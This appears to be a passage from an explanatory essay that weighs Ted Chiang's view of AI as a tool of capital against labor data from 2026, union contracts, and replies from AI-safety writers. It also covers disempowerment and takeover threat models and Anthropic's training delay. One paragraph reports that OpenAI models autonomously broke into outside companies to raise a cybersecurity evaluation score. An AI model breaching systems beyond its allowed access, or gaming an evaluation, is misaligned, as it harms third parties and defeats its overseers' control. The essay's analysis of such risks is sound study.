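That contract bars studios from using AI to replace writers, as Blix and Glimmer note. According to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*, studios must also tell writers when material they give them comes from AI, and they may not force writers to use AI tools. The guild also won minimum staff numbers for writers' rooms, which protect jobs whether or not AI is the reason for cutting them.

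The contract ran out on May 1, 2026. This time there was no strike, and the Associated Press (2026) reported that 90% of voters approved a four-year deal. The Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* (minimum basic agreement) explains that any terms the two sides did not amend stay in force. The AI terms of 2023 therefore last until May 2030.

The main addition covers training data. Screen Daily reports that a studio must notify the guild in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a generative AI system, and the guild can ask to discuss the license and payment for the writers. A right to ask for a discussion is much weaker than a right to be paid, and The A.V. Club found the contract summary fairly light on AI. Hollywood's actors ratified their own four-year contract in June 2026, which their leaders say protects them against synthetic performers (Dalton, 2026, *Actors'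 union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*).

The writers' case bears on Chiang's claim that companies will choose whatever AI does most for shareholder value. The guild bargains with the major studios together, so a studio that follows the terms is not at a disadvantage to a rival that ignores them. In the McGuirk interview, Doctorow credits collective bargaining with the only success anyone has had in stopping AI in the creative industries. "Stopping" is too strong, because the contract restricts only certain uses. It also can't make studios commission more shows, and the guild's leaders spoke of "industry contraction" in 2026. The guild has kept what it won, but it is unclear how many writing jobs the terms have saved.

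### Bargaining over information

Writers gained by limiting AI, but that doesn't settle whether AI could help labor against capital, which Chiang doubted again in October 2026. AI might do so by giving workers something new to sell. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users pool their information and bargain over it with AI companies.

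They argue that because copying information costs almost nothing, competition pushes its price towards zero, and most of the value goes to whoever has the money and computers to exploit it at scale. In their view, AI makes this worse because it can extract what is useful from a text without copying the parts the law protects. In the extreme case, which they call a "capital singularity", nearly all the economic power ends up with a handful of companies, or even one.

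Vincent and colleagues propose that each group appoint a trusted intermediary, similar to a guild, to negotiate payment, reporting and limits on what AI companies may do with the data. Members would have to withhold their work from companies that refused to deal. Governments would have to promise not to treat such groups as illegal cartels, and researchers would need better ways to measure how much a dataset improves a model. The proposal does not rely on regulation alone, because AI companies have political influence and operate across borders, or on freely available models, because the best ones may stay private and running any of them well takes capital.

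Doctorow rejects a related remedy, copyright, arguing that forty years of stronger copyright made media companies richer and artists poorer. Butterick, a lawyer for creators suing AI companies, disagrees in practice. The guild's new licensing clause suggests Doctorow has a point, because the studios license the scripts and writers get some of the money only if a contract requires it. Collective bargaining is meant to secure such a contract.

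The plan would work best for people who keep producing something AI companies need and can't get elsewhere, such as fresh reporting. It offers much less to a call center agent, whose recorded conversations usually belong to the employer. A company can also train on work by people outside the group, and it already has whatever it collected before the group formed.

### Where the savings go

A hypothetical company illustrates what a fall in the labor share can and can't show. It has €10 million of value added and pays €6 million in wages, so its labor share is 60%. For simplicity, the other €4 million goes to the owners. The company then replaces workers who cost €1.2 million with an AI service that costs €0.4 million, and its sales stay the same.

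Because the firm buys the AI service from another company, its value added falls to €9.6 million. Wages fall to €4.8 million. What happens next depends on who gets the €0.8 million saved.

| | Before | Owners keep the saving | Customers get it through lower prices | Remaining staff get it as raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value added | €10.0m | €9.6m | €8.8m | €9.6m |
| Wages | €6.0m | €4.8m | €4.8m | €5.6m |
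| Left for owners | €4.0m | €4.8m | €4.0m | €4.0m |
| Labor share | 60% | 50% | 54.5% | 58.3% |

The labor share falls in every case, but owners gain only if they keep the savings. If competitors buy the same AI and cut their prices, the savings go to customers and profit does not change. The workers who lost their jobs benefit from this only as customers.

Suppose instead that the AI company charges €0.6 million, half the old wages, as in Doctorow's version of the pitch. If the owners keep the rest, the labor share is 4.8/9.4, or 51.1%. That looks slightly better for labor than 50%, although the workers have lost just as much and the difference has gone to the AI company. A firm's labor share can therefore leave out gains to capital at other companies. National figures include the AI companies, but they mix the effects of AI with everything else in the economy.

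### Pay and jobs in 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits were 49.6% of American gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country. The International Business Times (December 2026), in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...*, reported that 2026 was on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which the share was below half.

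Chiang would expect this, but the figure only coincides with the spread of AI. Butterick cites figures in which productivity has grown far more than wages since 1973, so the trend is much older than the technology. The measure also counts the wear and aging of equipment as part of income, so a country that fills data centers with chips that soon go out of date will see labor's share fall somewhat even if owners take home no more. But unlike the Belgian wage data, the measure includes most executives' pay, so it may understate how much ordinary employees have lost.

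Unemployment was low in November, at 4.0%, though hiring had stalled and payrolls had shrunk by 6,000 since the month before, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). The low rate counts against any claim that AI has already caused mass unemployment, but it is little help in judging Blix's argument, in which people keep working for lower pay.

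Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reported that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The count relies on the companies' own explanations. Some may be using AI as the kind of excuse Chiang described, especially if investors reward them for it, and others may not mention AI because they want to avoid bad publicity. The total comes to about 5,000 layoffs a month in a country with more than 150 million jobs. It leaves out people whom companies never hired.

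Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend. AI is a fairly direct cause of these jobs, but they come from building the technology, and many will end when construction is finished. They outnumber the announced layoffs, but it would be a mistake to subtract one figure from the other, because a laid-off graphic designer is unlikely to become an electrician in Texas. Goldman sees AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

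Some of the best evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from data on young workers. Jacobin cites Stanford economists who found in payroll records that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the fields most exposed to AI fell 16% in just over a year. Sharp and colleagues describe research showing that companies in exposed industries have hired fewer juniors while senior employment has held steady or grown. A general slump would not obviously produce this pattern. But technology companies had other reasons to hire fewer beginners after the pandemic boom, so AI may not have caused the whole decline.

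The split fits poorly with the simplest version of Blix's theory. If AI let employers replace expensive experts with cheap beginners, beginners should be in demand. Experienced workers seem to have kept their bargaining power so far, while AI does the routine work that companies used to give to trainees. Experienced workers could lose that power as AI takes on harder tasks.

Call centers are a good test of Chiang's fear that companies will use AI as a cheap substitute for employees. Revelio Labs (October 2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, found that worldwide employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of chatbots, which suggests but doesn't establish that chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who moved on found other customer service,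 sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Yet the Philippine industry association says its contact center and business process companies added about 60,000 workers in 2025, as The Straits Times (November 2026) reported in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* Some of the work may have moved to lower-wage countries, as it did long before chatbots.

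## How AI safety writers answered

Zvi Mowshowitz answered the McKinsey essay in his weekly AI newsletter in May 2023, soon after it appeared. He thinks superintelligence could kill everyone, a danger Chiang had set aside, but most of his reply is about business and economics.

### Mowshowitz's objections

Mowshowitz replied that the story of King Midas is about careless wording as well as greed, because greedy people often fail to think their wishes through. A greedy owner will tell an AI to be as greedy as possible, and the results could be bad for everyone, including the owner. Chiang can accept this and still hold that the wish itself is the deeper problem. But he can no longer treat greed and careless wording as competing morals of the story, since a company in a hurry for profit is also likely to give careless instructions.

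Mowshowitz thought that handing a decision to AI can make a company easier to hold responsible, because people expect software decisions to have sensible reasons. A manager can turn down a job applicant on a hunch, but if a program turns down thousands, a lawyer can ask how it works and test it on invented applicants. Mowshowitz admitted that executives can also blame an algorithm for their decisions, but said they can do the same with simple formulas.

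Air Canada's failure to shift responsibility to its chatbot supports his view. But someone needs the right to examine the program, and laid-off employees seldom have it. Chiang's worry also appears in later work on AI risk. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a diffusion of responsibility in which developers have less reason to be careful because they expect that nobody will go to prison for what their system does.

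Mowshowitz's own complaints about McKinsey were that it extracts as much money as it can from its clients, makes them look serious, helps them fight office politics and absorbs talented people who could do something better. He had none of these worries about AI. Chiang could reply that he was comparing how executives use the two, and that some of these faults carry over to AI anyway. For example, an executive who wants to close a rival's department can commission an AI analysis as easily as a consultant's report.

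Mowshowitz mainly objected that Chiang had argued for more redistribution, with or without AI, but had given no reason to oppose AI itself. Chiang would probably accept the first part, since he looks to economic policy for the remedy. He answers the second with the example of an imaginary machine that turns toxic waste into food, which he uses to argue that people shouldn't excuse a harm by pointing to a remedy they don't have yet. The two also disagree about values, as Mowshowitz doubted that the phrase "economic justice" makes sense.

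He also thought it far from obvious that AI will increase inequality. That was a fair complaint in 2023, when many people assumed it would. The American figures for late 2026 fit Chiang's prediction better than the opposite one, but they aren't conclusive.

In a concession that matters more than most of his objections, Mowshowitz worried that AI would strengthen competition until people lost their slack, the spare time and money that let them do something other than what pays best. Companies now have selfish reasons to treat people decently, because they need to keep up morale and attract good staff. If replacing an employee costs €20,000 in recruiting and training, a sensible employer will spend almost that much to keep them from leaving. If software can take over the job for €2,000, the employer has much less reason to try to keep them.

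This is close to what Chiang meant by sharpening the knife blade of capitalism. Like the deskilling Blix describes, it could hurt even people who keep their jobs.

### Alexander on corporations and projection

Scott Alexander's January 2018 post on Slate Star Codex replies to Chiang's 2017 essay about Musk's strawberry-picking AI, so it does not address what Chiang later wrote about consultants.

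Alexander agreed that corporations and superintelligent machines might behave alike, since both could pursue a single goal and ignore everything else people value. Facebook's employees know that people enjoy offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He expected a superintelligence to be in a similar position. This is a good answer to Chiang's question of why such a brilliant machine wouldn't step back and question its plan, because the machine might understand that people would hate the plan but have no reason to care.

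Alexander denied that this likeness makes fears of AI absurd. He pointed out that a fusion power plant would resemble a star, yet nobody concludes that fusion power is impossible. If anything, the comparison supports those fears. Corporations consist entirely of human beings and still do things that most human beings dislike, so it is hard to see why a machine would be safer.

Alexander was also unimpressed by the charge that technologists were projecting their own ruthlessness onto machines. As a psychiatrist, he had seen amateurs explain away a patient's fear that her husband hated their children, only to learn that the husband was abusing them. He credited the theory that AI could be dangerous to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and said technology executives took it up later. He compared Chiang's argument to dismissing global warming because Hollywood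 celebrities talk about it and Hollywood has scandals of its own.

Several commenters thought Alexander had missed the point. komponisto wrote that Chiang was really arguing about capitalism, which Chiang considered dangerous for the same reasons billionaires considered AI dangerous. yodelyak added that capitalism might be a large part of the AI problem, because companies that put money first were the most likely to build a dangerous system.

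That is a fair account of what Chiang cared about, but he had also claimed that a superintelligence might just as well be a harmless mathematician. Commenters also replied to this, arguing that a machine whose only goal was to prove theorems could always use more computers, and that people and their cities are made of useful material. AI safety writers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources. The argument doesn't establish how likely such a machine is, but it shows that a harmless-sounding goal doesn't guarantee safety.

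### Can both dangers be real?

One company could both misuse an obedient AI and be responsible for a rogue one, even if they are the same system at different times. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three camps, which expect AI to lead to one actor's dominance, human extinction, or the replacement of workers. They note that many experts hold more than one of these views.

An incident in 2026 makes it harder to share Chiang's doubt that AI will develop goals of its own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models, acting autonomously, had breached outside companies, including Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training its models.

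In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) argue that a language model continues a plot that people have set in motion and cannot notice that the plot has become absurd. A truly general intelligence, they say, would stop and question the instruction. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, likewise call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They compare the models to markets and bureaucracies, much as Chiang does.

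These descriptions of models may be good, but they offer little protection from a model's actions. The models pursued a high score by means that OpenAI had not intended, which meets half of the definition of rogue AI. The other half is resisting correction, and breaking into a company for a better score doesn't establish that. The incident is far from the takeover that AI safety writers fear, but it shows that a system can pursue an unwanted goal, whether or not one accepts Chiang's case against machine minds.

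### Lovely joins the two concerns

Garrison Lovely, the former McKinsey consultant who supplied Chiang's phrase "willing executioners", treats AI's service to capital and its threat to human survival as connected. In an early 2024 cover story for Jacobin, a socialist magazine, he argued that the pursuit of profit is driving AI companies towards a technology that some of their own leaders think could cause human extinction.

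An obedient AI that could do any job would appeal to employers because it would need no wages and would never join a union. Lovely also expected that a system powerful enough to threaten humanity would be so valuable that it would be harder to turn off than the New York Stock Exchange. He takes Chiang's comparison between corporations and superintelligence seriously, but he isn't reassured when his friends on the left tell him that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence.

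Profit can make a company reckless because the company doesn't bear the full cost of a disaster. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion can gain $500 billion by releasing a system early, with a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, twice the gain. But the developer can lose no more than its own value, so its expected loss is only $10 billion, and releasing early looks very profitable. Lovely had made a similar complaint about McKinsey.

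One reader objected that the Soviet Union had no shareholders but still built nuclear and biological weapons and had accidents such as Chernobyl. Lovely acknowledged that the philosopher David Chalmers had made a similar point to him about socialist societies and advanced AI. He thought companies would still push harder, since they profit directly from replacing labor, while governments must also consider stability and popular support. That seems right for the leading American developers, but it means that ending the profit motive would not end the race between countries.

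### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025, safety researchers began to treat the loss of labor's economic power as a possible route to catastrophe. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments have served people as well as they have partly because people control them deliberately, through voting, strikes and choices about what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. Labor receives about 60% of American output by the paper's measure, which is broader than the one that fell below half in 2026. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of output.

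If AI does most of the work, this second source of influence disappears. Workers who lose their wages can buy less, so companies have less reason to make what they want. Companies use their growing wealth to influence politics. A state funded by taxes on AI profits needs its citizens less and has less reason to listen to them. Each change makes the others harder to reverse. All of this could happen even if every AI system obeyed its designers.

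Chiang would recognize most of these steps, but he expects the owners to win. Kulveit and colleagues think the owners may lose control too. For example, the owner of one shipping company might approve every large contract, while the owner of a second lets an AI decide within seconds. If the AI decides well, the second company takes the first one's business, and the first owner must either stop approving contracts or sell. Eventually people may own companies they neither direct nor understand.

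The outcome has two versions. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably on dividends or a basic income but have less and less say in how the economy runs. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

The step from owners losing control to owners losing their wealth needs more argument. Shareholders in large companies leave nearly all decisions to managers and still collect their dividends. For owners to lose their wealth too, courts and governments would have to stop enforcing their claims, or those claims would have to lose most of their purchasing power. This is why the argument by Kulveit and colleagues requires the state to weaken along with the economy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for combining gradual human disempowerment with uninterrupted progress in AI. If institutions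 decayed badly enough, they might also stop supporting the chip factories and power grids that AI requires.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, stay closer to Chiang on who wins. They begin with a process inside large companies that they call pyramid replacement. When an AI can do a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, the company first hires fewer beginners. It later lays off junior staff, then managers, and in a few companies the board finally replaces the executives. The drop in employment among young workers in fields exposed to AI fits the first stage, though it can't confirm the later ones.

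These writers next argue that AI will change what money can buy. At present, a rich investor who wants a brilliant scientist has to find one, recognize the talent and persuade the scientist to take the job. An AI scientist could be copied for anyone who can pay for the computers, and it would have no vision of its own to defend. Investors could then turn capital directly into skilled work. Talented poor people would lose their main way of challenging the rich, and whoever owned a lot when AI replaced labor would keep a permanent advantage.

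"The Intelligence Curse" is named after the resource curse, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their citizens. A government that gets its money from oil gains little by educating people. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their money from AI to face the same incentive. In their best case, society resembles a richer, more unequal Norway, where oil wealth benefits everyone. In a worse case, AI trillionaires form an aristocracy. The worst case ends in extinction, after a long period in which economic and political incentives favor AI over human prosperity, so even AI's owners may not be safe.

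Norway also shows that voters can avoid the curse and keep control of a resource if their institutions are strong enough before the money arrives. Drago and Laine accept this in their remedies, which include strengthening democratic institutions, protecting society against AI disasters, and building AI that makes people more useful instead of replacing them. The last remedy departs further from Chiang, who doubts that technology can do much for labor.

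The safety writers' argument creates a problem for Chiang's remedy. He wants governments to distribute the gains from AI, but governments have usually listened to workers partly because they needed them. If AI removes that need, redistribution becomes both more necessary and harder to win, which is a reason to settle the rules early.

Drago and Laine also offer a partial answer to Mowshowitz's doubts about inequality. They cite the researcher Matthew Barnett, who guessed that human wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level before 2045. His reasons include the fixed supply of land and that people, unlike software, need food. Wages could fall that far because an employer won't pay a person more than it costs to run a machine that does the same work.

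### Anthropic's six-week delay

Chiang predicted that most companies would choose shareholder value over AI constrained by principles. He was writing about what companies buy, but a developer that slows down voluntarily is a related test of whether companies will put principles before shareholder value.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and was mainly meant to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision,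 and called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic did this under pressure from shareholders as well as rivals. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company had gone public less than two weeks earlier. It would be odd for a company that always put profit ahead of restraint to slow down then. But the shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. One morning's price is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to something else. Still, if slowing down didn't hurt the share price, it is a poor test of whether the company would sacrifice profit for restraint.

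The delay also appears to achieve very little by itself. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports modeling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which found that the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. A six-week delay has such a small effect because Anthropic's other research continues. The estimate covers only timing, however, and six weeks of security work could be worth much more than three days if it prevents someone from stealing the model.

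Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones. Lifland expects this to matter more than the training delay. If Anthropic kept doing this throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During each wait, researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the race to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likened the company's offer to slowing to 85 km/h.

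Some readers of the announcement wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and had little to postpone. Another reader replied that the company was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety, which is a sacrifice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judged that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

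Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that restraint can survive competition through a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. This is a case of labor influencing capital, though these workers are unusually scarce and well paid. Their influence depends on AI companies needing human researchers, and those companies are trying to automate AI research.

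He also accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom. So do the 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The July statement asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for everyone. He has voluntarily adopted 14 days, which is about what one would expect from Chiang's argument, since his company cannot bind its rivals.
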